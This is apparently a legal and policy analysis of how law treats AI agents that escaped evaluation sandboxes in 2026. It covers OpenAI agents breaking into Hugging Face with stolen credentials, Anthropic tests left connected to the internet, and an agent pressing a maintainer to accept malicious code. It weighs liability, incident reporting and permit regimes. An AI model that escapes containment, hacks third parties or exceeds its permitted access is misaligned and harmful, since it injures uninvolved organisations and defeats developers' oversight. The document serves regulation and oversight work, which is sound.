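| Escaped from isolation: GPT-5.6 Sol | No (clear) | Depends mainly on the risk element (disputed) | Yes, if already on the EU market; duty to report uncertain (disputed) | Deployment without a permit (disputed) |
| Escaped from isolation: OpenAI's research model | No (clear) | Depends mainly on the risk element (disputed) | Only if earlier internal use counts (disputed) | Deployment without a permit (disputed) |

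## Liability that applies whether a system is being tested or deployed

Prosecutors, victims and state officials can take a developer to court over what its agents did during an evaluation, even if no AI law treats the evaluation as deployment. The laws they would rely on, most of them older than AI agents, cover computer break-ins, negligence, data breaches, misleading the public and endangering the community.

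### Computer-misuse offences

Laws against hacking protect whoever owns the computer, so calling an intrusion a test does not excuse it. A prosecutor must show that the access was unauthorised and that the defendant had a particular state of mind.

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Authorisation is the easier element. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared it to a gate that is either up or down. The researchers who tested agents on a university's network had the university's permission, but OpenAI's agents had no authorisation when they entered Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 with stolen credentials and software exploits.

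Intent is harder to prove. The Act also punishes people who recklessly damage a computer through unauthorised access, but only if they intended the access. A victim with losses of at least $5,000 can sue under the Act, but must also prove that the access was intentional.

The closest precedent is a program that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in 1988 as an experiment. It was supposed to spread harmlessly across the early internet and expose its weak security, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers around the country. Morris argued that he had not meant to damage anything. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorised access, so his experimental purpose was no defence. OpenAI is in a better position because it had tried to keep its agents away from other people's computers, whereas Morris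 wrote his program to enter them.

British law has the same difficulty, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person must intend to secure access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern a particular computer, so a tester who told an agent to break into any website, without naming one, could be guilty. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. It also covers "causing an act to be done", which could describe running an agent. But the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised, and HSF Kramer doubts that someone who didn't know the agent would attack an outsider meets this requirement.

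Employers can be liable for wrongs that employees commit at work even if no manager knew, but no court has yet decided whether this rule applies to AI agents. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant.

A developer's legal position is worse if its staff know that agents are breaking into someone else's server and leave the test running, because a prosecutor can then point to a human decision. In June, OpenAI's staff decided not to stop a run that had set off a security alert, but the published accounts do not show that they knew of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

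Some harmful acts may not involve unauthorised access. During AISI's test, the agent that pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code submitted the code through a channel open to anyone.

### What care a tester owes to strangers

A victim can sue for negligence without proving intent, but must show that the tester owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a loss. HSF Kramer expects negligence claims to raise fewer conceptual problems than criminal charges, because courts can examine how the company designed the test and which safeguards it left out.

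California law starts from a general duty to use ordinary care to avoid injuring others. A common test of how much care is enough comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant who skips a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose checking a test's network connections costs $5,000 and would prevent a 1% chance of a break-in that does $2 million of damage. The expected loss is $20,000, so skipping the check is careless.

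Under this approach, the tests that Anthropic connected to the internet by mistake look hard to defend, because a simple check would have revealed the connection. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, so a jury might forgive the first escape. It would be less forgiving about what happened in July, because an OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in May. Switching off safeguards also raises *P*, so a tester who does this, even for good scientific reasons, should isolate the model more carefully.

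Common practice in testing models is relevant evidence, but it does not settle whether a company is liable. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. A company might argue that it tests models the same way as everyone else. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), however, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them.

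Many victims would find loss the hardest element to prove. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence when the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A company that spends money investigating a break-in and replacing passwords might face the same objection, unless it can treat altered or deleted data as property damage. The companies that did not notice Anthropic's models entering their systems may have lost too little to justify suing.

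Victims could try to claim strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Running hacking agents without safeguards is at least unusual. But courts also consider whether reasonable care could remove the danger, and properly isolating the test would probably remove most of it.

### Data-breach notices

Breach-notification laws require the organisation whose security failed to report the breach. Under the EU and UK data protection regulations, an organisation that controls personal data must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The duty applies whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. HSF Kramer points out that the breached organisation also faces scrutiny over its security.

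California requires businesses to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, but it defines personal information more narrowly than the European rules do, as a name combined with something like a Social Security number, a driving licence number or medical information. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that, according to the state, some of OpenAI's agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Those details are personal data under the European rules, but they would not by themselves require notice in California.

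These laws work badly when the victim has not noticed the intrusion. The deadline starts when the victim becomes aware of it, and the laws generally do not require the tester to tell the victim, even though the tester may have complete logs. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. A company that receives such a warning may have to notify regulators and customers at its own expense.

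### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

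The state's central allegation is that the break-in was foreseeable. It argues that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably, yet removed their safeguards and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight".

**Public nuisance.** In California, a public nuisance is something that substantially and unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state says OpenAI's testing threatens any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection.

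California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017, an appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes despite knowing its dangers, and ordered them to help pay for its removal. But that paint was already in many homes, whereas OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed a limited number of particular organisations, and that a risk of future attacks is not yet an interference with the public. The state's best answer is that the incidents kept recurring.

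The second claim, that OpenAI misled the public, relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had got out and failed to follow its own policies. The state must show that the statements were likely to deceive people, but not that anyone relied on them. OpenAI might reply that some of the statements were general descriptions of its aims, which are harder to prove false than a specific promise of constant oversight.

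According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The figure is for losses of control, which may not all have been break-ins at other companies. In one case the state describes, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. Stanciuc reports that other cases the state lists involved the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

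The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged nuisance, change its practices, give up the profits from those practices, and pay $2,500 per violation. The total can grow quickly because courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

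OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI has taken steps since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. The point about other labs could weaken OpenAI's legal defence, because an attack by agents under test is easier to foresee if every lab knows that such agents may misbehave.

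### Why the state did not lead with SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance section, but not SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the office could have put it first.

This choice lets the state avoid arguing over whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. Most or all of the 80 cases would not count as reportable losses of control, because those require death or injury, while nuisance and deception claims do not. SB 53 also provides penalties without expressly letting courts order safer testing, which is the main thing the state wants.

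The choice does not imply that OpenAI complied with SB 53. A large developer can owe penalties for breaking its own published safety framework or making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state comes close to alleging both. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

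### Other states and private plaintiffs

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* summarises a letter that a coalition of 15 states, not including California, had sent to OpenAI in August. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. They said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

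The demand to stop resembles a permit rule, because it would make OpenAI prove safety before it could continue. The states cannot impose such a rule by letter and would have to persuade a court to do so. The request to preserve records has more practical effect, since a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties in later litigation.

Pennsylvania's announcement says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. The model was not released in the sense the frontier laws use, but the mistake matters little to the states' case. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, which was on the market. PPC Land (2026) lists public nuisance, negligence and deceptive practices among the claims. The same legal theories can therefore apply before and after release.

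Four nonprofit groups went further on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. It cites the Hugging Face attack and a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

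Their suit faces obstacles that California's does not. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, which may help the groups. They would still have to convince a judge to halt much of an industry under a general consumer statute, and even a court that agreed about the danger might prefer a narrower order.

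### Lawsuits compared with permits and reporting rules

Lawsuits can cover conduct that legislators did not anticipate. They do not depend on how much computing power went into a model or whether anyone has released it, and a negligence claim can compensate the victim, unlike a report to a state office. Lawsuits can also force disclosure. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order fuller answers and to penalize OpenAI if it refuses.

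Regulators can act faster under a permit system than through a lawsuit. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the 2023 crash, whereas the state took four months to sue OpenAI, and a suit is only the first step towards an order. A permit system also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to satisfy the regulator that its vehicles are safe to get a driverless permit, whereas in court the state has to prove that OpenAI's testing was unlawful.

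Suits also depend on someone discovering the harm. Reporting rules can reveal near misses if legislators define incidents broadly enough. The threat of a suit also doesn't help a developer determine in advance what kind of isolation or monitoring will be adequate. A judgment against OpenAI might give other companies some guidance, but a settlement would bind only OpenAI.

A company can reduce its exposure to claims about misleading statements by promising less. SB 53 limits this tactic by requiring safety frameworks with specific commitments, which the attorney general can compare with what the company did. A victim suing for negligence could also use the framework as evidence of the precautions the company thought necessary.

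## What duties would follow if live-network evaluations counted as deployment

If California counted an evaluation on a live network as deployment and changed nothing else, a developer would have to publish one more document before the test. The developer still wouldn't have to report most break-ins afterwards, because the state's incident rules don't depend on deployment. Rules modelled on the EU's real-world tests or on California's vehicle permits would require much more, though some of their duties fit AI agents poorly.

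An invented example shows the differences. A large frontier developer in San Francisco, with an office in Dublin and annual revenue of $10 billion, wants to measure the hacking ability of an unreleased model. From Monday 1 to Friday 5 March 2027 it runs 1,000 agents, which may download software from a list of approved websites but should reach nothing else. On 3 March one agent gets around this restriction, enters a furniture retailer's server and copies a file of customers' names and addresses. The agent injures nobody, damages nothing and does not try to hide its actions from the developer. The developer repeats the test every week and has run it twice more by 20 March, when an engineer reads the logs and discovers the intrusion.

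Only the first column of the table describes law that applies to such a test. The other three are inferences from rules for product launches, high-risk systems and cars. The EU column assumes that the developer runs the test from Dublin and that the EU has extended Article 60 to general-purpose agents. The last column assumes that California has created a testing permit for agents and a regulator to issue it.

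| | California law today | California law, test counted as deployment | EU-style permission | Vehicle-style permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Publish a safety framework | Same, plus a transparency report by 1 March | Plan by 26 January; approval or silence by 25 February; registration and any consent by 28 February | Isolated and supervised trials, safety case, $5 million in cover, permit |
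| 1–5 March | Follow the framework | Same | Oversight by qualified staff; reversible results | Constant monitoring; staff able to stop any agent |
| After 20 March | Probably no report | Probably no report | Reduce the harm or suspend testing; report by 4 April if the incident is serious | Report by 25 March if the intrusion counts as a serious crash; keep logs until 3 March 2030 |
| Authority | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general for penalties | Same | Probably the AI Office | The new regulator |
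| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Same | Mostly left to member states; 1% of turnover for misleading an authority | Loss of the permit |

### The two versions of California law

SB 53 already requires the developer to comply with its own framework. If the developer promised in that framework that staff would watch every agent with internet access, and nobody was watching on 3 March, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.01% of the developer's revenue.

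The intrusion itself is probably not a critical safety incident, since it hurt nobody, cost far less than $1 billion and did not involve deceiving the developer. If it were, the developer would have until 4 April to tell the Office of Emergency Services. In Illinois the deadline would be 72 hours, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). But the definition of an incident is the same, so the developer would probably not have to report it there either.

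The retailer could file a report itself, but it would first have to work out that the intruder was a frontier model. The copy of SB 53 in AGORA requires the office to accept reports from the public, although the office has to review only those from developers.

If the legislature extended "deploy" to any use of a frontier model on a live network, the developer's transparency report would be due before the hacking test. The report would have to give the model's release date, even though the model may never be released. It would also have to summarise the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. The hacking test is one of those assessments, but it would not yet have results, so the developer could describe only earlier, isolated tests.

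A developer would need one report for each new or substantially modified model, and it explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. If it tested the same model every week, it might need one report for the whole year, but if it tested a newly trained version each week, it might need 52. It could redact trade secrets and details that would weaken its security, which might leave little of interest in a report on a secret model. It would have to describe what it had removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

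The new definition would also require the developer to carry out the review that its framework prescribes for deployment decisions before connecting the agents. SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, so an employee who knew that a live test was about to start without a transparency report could report this with legal protection.

On 20 March, however, the developer would be in the same position as under current law. To require a report on this intrusion, legislators would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident, which they could do without classifying the test as deployment.

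### A permission like the EU's

Under the EU's procedure, the developer would start preparing at least five weeks before the test. The approving authority would probably be the AI Office, which, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), is the sole supervisor of systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model. It is unclear whether the developer could treat the AI Office's silence as approval, because under the EU AI Act's *Article 60* this depends on national law.

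Inspectors could arrive unannounced while the agents ran. To send the test data from Dublin to San Francisco, the developer would need the safeguards that EU law requires for transfers abroad. The logs from 3 March might contain the retailer's customer file, so this requirement could slow down the engineers trying to find out what had happened.

Once it discovered the intrusion, the developer would have to reduce the harm immediately or suspend its weekly tests. The intrusion might qualify as a serious incident because the agent copied personal data. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision report serious incidents directly to it, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows up to 15 days in most cases, so the deadline would be 4 April, the same as California's. The AI Office could then suspend or end the tests.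 Under the Act's *Article 76*, an authority that does so must explain its reasons to its counterparts in other member states where the company has tested the system.

The penalties are less clear. The Act's main penalty provision (RGPD's *Article 99*) lists the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and Article 60 is not among them. Member states set their own penalties for breaking Article 60's conditions. A developer that misleads an authority in reply to a request can be fined €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. In this example, that is about $100 million. The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers, so an extended permission would need to specify which fines the office could impose.

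The developer could risk more if it broke a condition of the permission and lost the protection it gives. An authority might then argue that the developer had put the agent into service, and that the model inside the agent therefore counted as placed on the market. Under the 3% limit on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine for this developer would be about $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

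### A permit like the one for vehicles

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble the road before it takes them on the road. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would first run its agents against copies of the approved websites. It would then complete a minimum amount of supervised testing on the live network and submit a safety case. The regulator could consult outside experts about the safety case.

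Regulators would need to rethink the DMV's minimum of 50,000 miles before applying it to AI agents. At 25 miles per hour, that distance takes 2,000 hours, which 1,000 agents running at once would accumulate in two hours. The requirement would be harder to meet if each agent needed its own human supervisor, as each car does during the first stage of testing. Twenty supervisors, for example, would each have to work 100 hours.

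The DMV tells applicants within ten business days whether it has received all the documents, but has no deadline for its decision. At the DMV's rates, a driverless permit for 1,000 agents would cost $8,550, so the main cost would be preparing the safety case.

The most useful rule for this example lets the DMV restrict, suspend or revoke a driverless testing permit if vehicles operate outside the conditions in the application, even if nobody gets hurt. Under a similar rule, the developer would have violated its permit as soon as the agent got past the list of approved websites. The regulator would not have to decide whether copying a customer file was serious enough to act on.

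The vehicle rules also let the regulator demand information after a credible report from the public or from a publicly accessible website, so the retailer's complaint could start an inquiry before the developer had read its logs. If the regulator suspended the permit, the developer would have to stop all its live tests until it had described how it fixed the problem.

The testing rules set no fines, and their heaviest sanction is revocation. For a company that has to test its models before each release, revocation could cost far more than $1 million. But the DMV can skip its usual 15 days' notice only for an "imminent hazard", which its rules define by the likelihood of severe injury. Stolen customer records would not qualify unless legislators redefined the term for software.

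### Duties that suit a product better than a test

A notice about the test would be more useful than a transparency report, which helps people decide whether and how to use a model. The retailer had no such decision to make, and a list of supported languages would not have helped it recognise the intruder. Before driverless testing, the DMV requires a company to tell local authorities in writing where and when the vehicles will run, how many there will be, and whom to contact. An AI developer could similarly publish the network addresses its agents will use, the hours of the test and a phone number that someone will answer.

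Informed consent is harder to adapt. Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires it from the subjects of a test, meaning the natural persons who take part. The retailer is a company and its customers took no part, so the developer could comply without asking anyone. If legislators extended the rule to everyone the test might affect, the developer would be unable to comply, because it could not know on 28 February whose server an agent would enter on 3 March.

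Consent works when the tester knows the target, as it did for the university network that Lin and colleagues tested. A rule could therefore prohibit directing agents to attack any live system whose owner has not agreed. This would separate authorised penetration tests from intrusions, but it would not protect third parties from an agent that ignores its instructions.

The EU's condition that people can reverse the system's results has a similar weakness. The developer could delete its copy of the customer file and tell the retailer, but it could not prove that no other copy existed.

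A weekly test would be unworkable if each run needed its own approval with a 30-day wait. The delay matters less if the authority approves a whole programme of runs. Article 60 allows a test to last six months, enough for 26 weekly runs under one plan. The two-year vehicle permit would cover about 100.

But a long approval may cover a model that did not exist when the authority granted the approval. The DMV asks for each test vehicle's software version, yet its list of changes that require a modified driverless permit does not mention new software. The same omission would be serious for agents. AISI kept relying on a risk judgement it had made about earlier models, and newer models then acted against strangers. A permit for agents should therefore require a new assessment when the developer switches to a substantially more capable model, though not for every weekly version.

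### Duties that carry over more easily

The duty to name a responsible operator would need little change. A vehicle manufacturer must give the DMV each test driver's name and licence number, and a person with authority to bind the company signs the list of vehicles under penalty of perjury. One employee cannot follow 1,000 agents, so the operator would have to rely on automatic monitoring and respond to its alerts, much as remote staff do for driverless cars. It would still help to know in advance who must answer an alert, including at night. In June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run, and they let the run continue.

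A duty to stop the test would be easier to meet for agents than for vehicles. A car that stops in traffic can block an ambulance, whereas a developer can shut down 1,000 agents at once without endangering anyone. The shutdown may not undo everything, because a program that an agent has installed on someone else's computer could keep running. The developer also has to notice a problem before it can respond. AISI stopped its test within an hour of noticing unusual data, but by then its agents' earliest actions had gone unnoticed for about three days.

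Insurance would help victims only if legislators changed what it covers. The DMV's $5 million requirement covers judgments for injury, death or property damage. The retailer's main costs would be investigating the intrusion and warning its customers, which may not count as any of these. Proof of insurance also doesn't make the developer liable, so the retailer would still have to win its case. But an insurer might prevent some intrusions by refusing to cover a developer that had not checked its network connections.

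Prompt log review matters more than a shorter reporting deadline in this example. All the deadlines start when the developer discovers the intrusion, so a developer that reads its logs late also reports late. If it discovers the intrusion on day 20, the authority would hear by day 35 under a 15-day limit and by day 23 under a 72-hour limit, 12 days sooner. If the developer instead had to review its logs within two days of the end of each test, it would discover the intrusion on day 7. Even under the 15-day limit, the authority would then hear by day 22, 13 days sooner than day 35, and the developer could fix the fault before the next two tests.

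Reviewing logs on this scale is feasible, since Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three incidents within a day. The vehicle rules require companies to report even when they had no crashes during a reporting period. A similar rule for AI developers could make these reviews routine, because they would have to check their logs each month to certify that their agents had stayed within their limits.

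A duty to report incidents promptly would suit tests as well as products, provided that the definition of an incident covers an agent leaving its approved limits. Otherwise the developer in the example could argue that it had nothing to report. The report should also go to the victim. None of the four sets of rules expressly requires the developer to tell the retailer about the stolen file, although the retailer needs the information most.

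A driverless test car must be able to give the owner's or operator's details after a collision. Agents could similarly identify their developer in the traffic they send, so a company that noticed an intruder would know whom to call. This would fail if an agent removed the identifier or worked through a computer it had taken over, as some of OpenAI's agents did. It would work better in a case like AISI's, where the agents had permission to be online.

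### What the duties would have changed in 2026

For the Hugging Face break-in, the most valuable duty would have been to suspend testing after an earlier breach. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access around 26 May. If the law had treated that access as a reportable incident, a report would have been due within 15 days, by about 10 June, a month before the break-in began. A rule like the DMV's could also have prevented OpenAI from resuming its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July until it explained how it had secured the package server.

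Counting from the alert on 27 June, a 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June, but a 15-day report would not have been due until 12 July, the day after the agents started breaking in. Even the earlier report would have helped only if the employees who saw the alert had recognised what it meant and an official had acted quickly.

A report to the authorities after the break-in would mainly have documented what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the attack. Anthropic also acted faster than California's 15-day deadline would have required. It had found three incidents by 24 July and disclosed them publicly on 30 July, nine days before a report would have been due.

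Anthropic's cases would have turned out differently if someone had checked the network connection before the first run. Regular log reviews might have been the next best protection. If Anthropic had discovered its January break-in in February instead of August, it could have fixed the connection before the April break-in. A report that other developers could read might also have led Google to check its own arrangements with Irregular before Gemini hacked three companies in May.

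An approval process might have led AISI to reassess the risk before the test began, and with live monitoring AISI could have cut off the agents on the first day. A transparency report would have changed nothing in any of these cases. Consent as Article 61 defines it would not have helped either, because none of the people affected had joined a test.

A permit requirement for tests on live networks would still have missed most of these evaluations. AISI connected its agents deliberately and would have known it needed a permit, but Anthropic and OpenAI believed their agents were isolated, so neither would have applied. To prevent those break-ins, the law would have had to require developers to verify and monitor the isolation, including in tests they did not expect to reach a live network.

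## Whether live-network evaluations should count as deployment, and the alternatives proposed

The case for regulating evaluations that can reach a live network is good, but the case for counting them as deployment is weaker. Arnold, Llerena and Küsters all criticised the law after the Hugging Face break-in, but they would add duties elsewhere rather than change the definition of deployment. The main frontier AI bill in Congress would do the same.

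### Strangers bear the risk

An agent that breaks into a company's server before launch exposes outsiders to the kind of harm that deployment duties are meant to prevent. Arnold and Llerena write that OpenAI's models "imposed a real cost on an uninvolved third party" before OpenAI had finished its internal testing. Hugging Face was arguably worse off than a customer, who chooses a product, can read its documentation and has a contract to rely on if it fails.

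However, companies endanger strangers in many ways that don't involve launching a product. When a chemical plant leaks, its owner has not put the chemicals on the market, and the law deals with the leak through safety rules and liability. The argument therefore justifies duties towards strangers, but not necessarily the duties that apply to a product launch.

### Models under test can be more dangerous

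Arnold and Llerena also expect a developer's internal models to usually be more capable than its public ones. The internal models may run with fewer safeguards, especially when testers want to know the most a model can do. They think the gap between internal and public models may grow as models gain abilities useful for both attack and defence and as developers use AI to speed up their own research. If so, the state laws require their main public disclosure at the wrong time, because it is due only when the developer restores the safeguards and releases the model.

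A released model can have hundreds of millions of users, while a test may involve a thousand agents for a week, so the released model may do more harm in total even though it is safer. OpenAI's test was dangerous because it combined an unrestricted model with a route to the internet. A law can target that combination and leave developers free to test unrestricted models in isolation.

### What the comparison with roads supports

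California's vehicle rules show that a legislature can regulate tests by where they happen. The EU official who thought the AI Act covers an escape reasoned similarly, from where the effects occurred.

Under California's rules, an engineer who drives a prototype on a public road with a testing permit is still testing. The rules are therefore a precedent for regulating risky tests as tests and reserving the "deployment" label for companies that ignore the permit system.

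Location is also easier to establish for cars, because a driver knows when the car has left the test track, while a developer may not know that its agents are online.

### Whether heavier duties would discourage testing

Legislators have repeatedly exempted tests for fear of discouraging them. California's frontier law exempts deception that a developer deliberately elicits in an evaluation, and one bill now in Congress exempts structured testing altogether. Arnold and Llerena, who want more regulation, similarly warn that if a company only has to report what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has an incentive to skip them or do them badly.

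Requiring a permit for live connections could also make tests less realistic. Testers might use a crude copy of the internet instead and miss a dangerous ability, which would then reach every customer.

A frontier developer could respond to an expensive permit by dropping its live-network test of hacking ability, since no American law requires one. Supporters of permits can point out that companies still test cars heavily in California, but carmakers need test miles to qualify for deployment.

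A better reply is that most of the evaluations behind the 2026 break-ins were never supposed to reach the internet. If the law had prohibited internet access, Anthropic and OpenAI could still have gotten everything they wanted from those tests. AISI would have lost some convenience. It could have put copies of common tools inside the test environment, but its agents would have had fewer tools to choose from.

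### Whether an accident can be a release

A developer decides to release a model, but nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should enter Hugging Face. The lawyer Barry Scannell made a similar objection to applying the EU's present wording to escapes, and it also counts against changing the definition to include them. State law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model, and a developer cannot meet that deadline for an event it did not foresee. If escapes counted as deployment, every escape would break this requirement, however careful the developer had been.

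The law does attach duties to accidents. For example, a shipping company must report an accidental oil spill. But those duties, which are to report, clean up and pay compensation, begin after the event, so they resemble an incident rule more than a launch rule.

A legislature could avoid the problem by covering only deliberate connections to live networks. The new definition would then apply to AISI's kind of test but not to the break-in that prompted the debate.

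### Relabelling tests and not looking for problems

Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. If each one had counted as proof of unlawful deployment, its lawyers might have advised against the search. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that governments learn about problems without punishing whoever finds them. They would also set minimum requirements, because leniency alone doesn't make an unwilling company look for problems.

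Developers could evade any rule that depends on the word "evaluation" by relabelling their runs. Such a rule would also miss intrusions during training, like those by OpenAI's agents in May. A rule that applied whenever an agent could reach computers its developer does not control would be harder to avoid. But it would cover a lot of harmless work, like looking up documentation on a public website, so it would need a further condition, such as a minimum level of hacking ability.

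### Duties triggered by capability or internal use

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps through which internal systems can escape oversight. A law's scope may be ambiguous, as with the EU's rules on a company's own use. A law may require a single assessment of a system that keeps changing. And regulators may not know enough about what happens inside a company to notice a problem. They trace these gaps to difficulties with measurement, incentives and access to information, and find that each way of closing them has trade-offs.

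One approach is to base duties on what a model can do. If a model passed a set level of hacking ability, its developer would have to secure it, isolate its tests and report failures, whether or not the developer released it. This would have covered OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release.

Someone has to test the model to find out whether it has passed the threshold, so the most dangerous evaluation may be the one that triggers the duties, which would then start too late to cover it. Legislators could avoid this problem by presuming that a new model is at least as capable as its predecessor until tests show otherwise. They could also keep using computing power as a rough substitute, as the state laws do, though it measures the size of the training run and is only weak evidence of hacking ability.

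Internal use is a less suitable trigger for this problem. It would cover an agent that writes a company's production code, which may matter more in the long run, but a model that staff only evaluate is not obviously in use. A legislature that chose this trigger would have to specify that evaluations count as use.

The second gap affects both triggers. An assessment from March may be of little use for judging a model that the developer has trained further by May, so the duty would have to apply again whenever a model's abilities change substantially.

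### Wider and more regular incident reports

Arnold and Llerena would make developers report events likely to change what governments or the public believe about the risks. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody got hurt. Developers would have to report an event even without proof of "loss of control" or "deception", terms that Arnold and Llerena consider hard to define. They would reserve narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

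Under such a rule, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the break-in, and probably also the unauthorised internet access that one of its teams noticed in May. Anthropic's four cases would qualify as security failures whether or not the models correctly identified their targets.

The reports would also contain more than existing laws require, which is little beyond the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena relay questions from Stephen Casper about the July break-in, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the prompts had pushed the agents towards this behaviour and how long OpenAI took to regain control. They want regulators to have investigative powers as well, since officials may not know what to ask until after a serious event.

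To limit the reporting burden, a developer could file a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR argues that regular reporting saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a launch. Ian Reynolds, Hugging Face's public policy manager for AI, has also called for "better standardized disclosure and transparency requirements", according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

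Reports protect later victims better than the first, but only if the information reaches someone who can use it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, and would let governments warn vulnerable companies and share findings with allies. The EU AI Act already allows the Commission and member states to make confidentiality agreements with other countries for this purpose.

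### Independent accident investigation

Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified services. In American road safety, the National Transportation Safety Board likewise investigated Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, although it happened during a test.

An investigator of this kind could have given the public a fuller account than it got in 2026. An official body could choose its own scope, whereas Wijk and colleagues worked within limits that OpenAI set. It could also compare Hugging Face's records with OpenAI's and examine suppliers such as Irregular, whose exercises several developers used. Küsters observes that the public knows only what two companies were willing to disclose about the break-in.

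He leaves open whether the EU's AI Office has the mandate or resources for such work. The office would need engineers who can read agents' logs and inspect a developer's network, and its staff is small. This option would place little burden on most testers, since only those with a serious incident would have to open their records. But investigators can examine only incidents they hear about, so the proposal depends on a duty to report them.

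For the short term, Küsters asks the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents from pre-release evaluations, through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. Clarification would help companies that are unsure what to do, but it could not create a binding duty for models outside Article 55, because guidance cannot extend the Act.

### Containment standards

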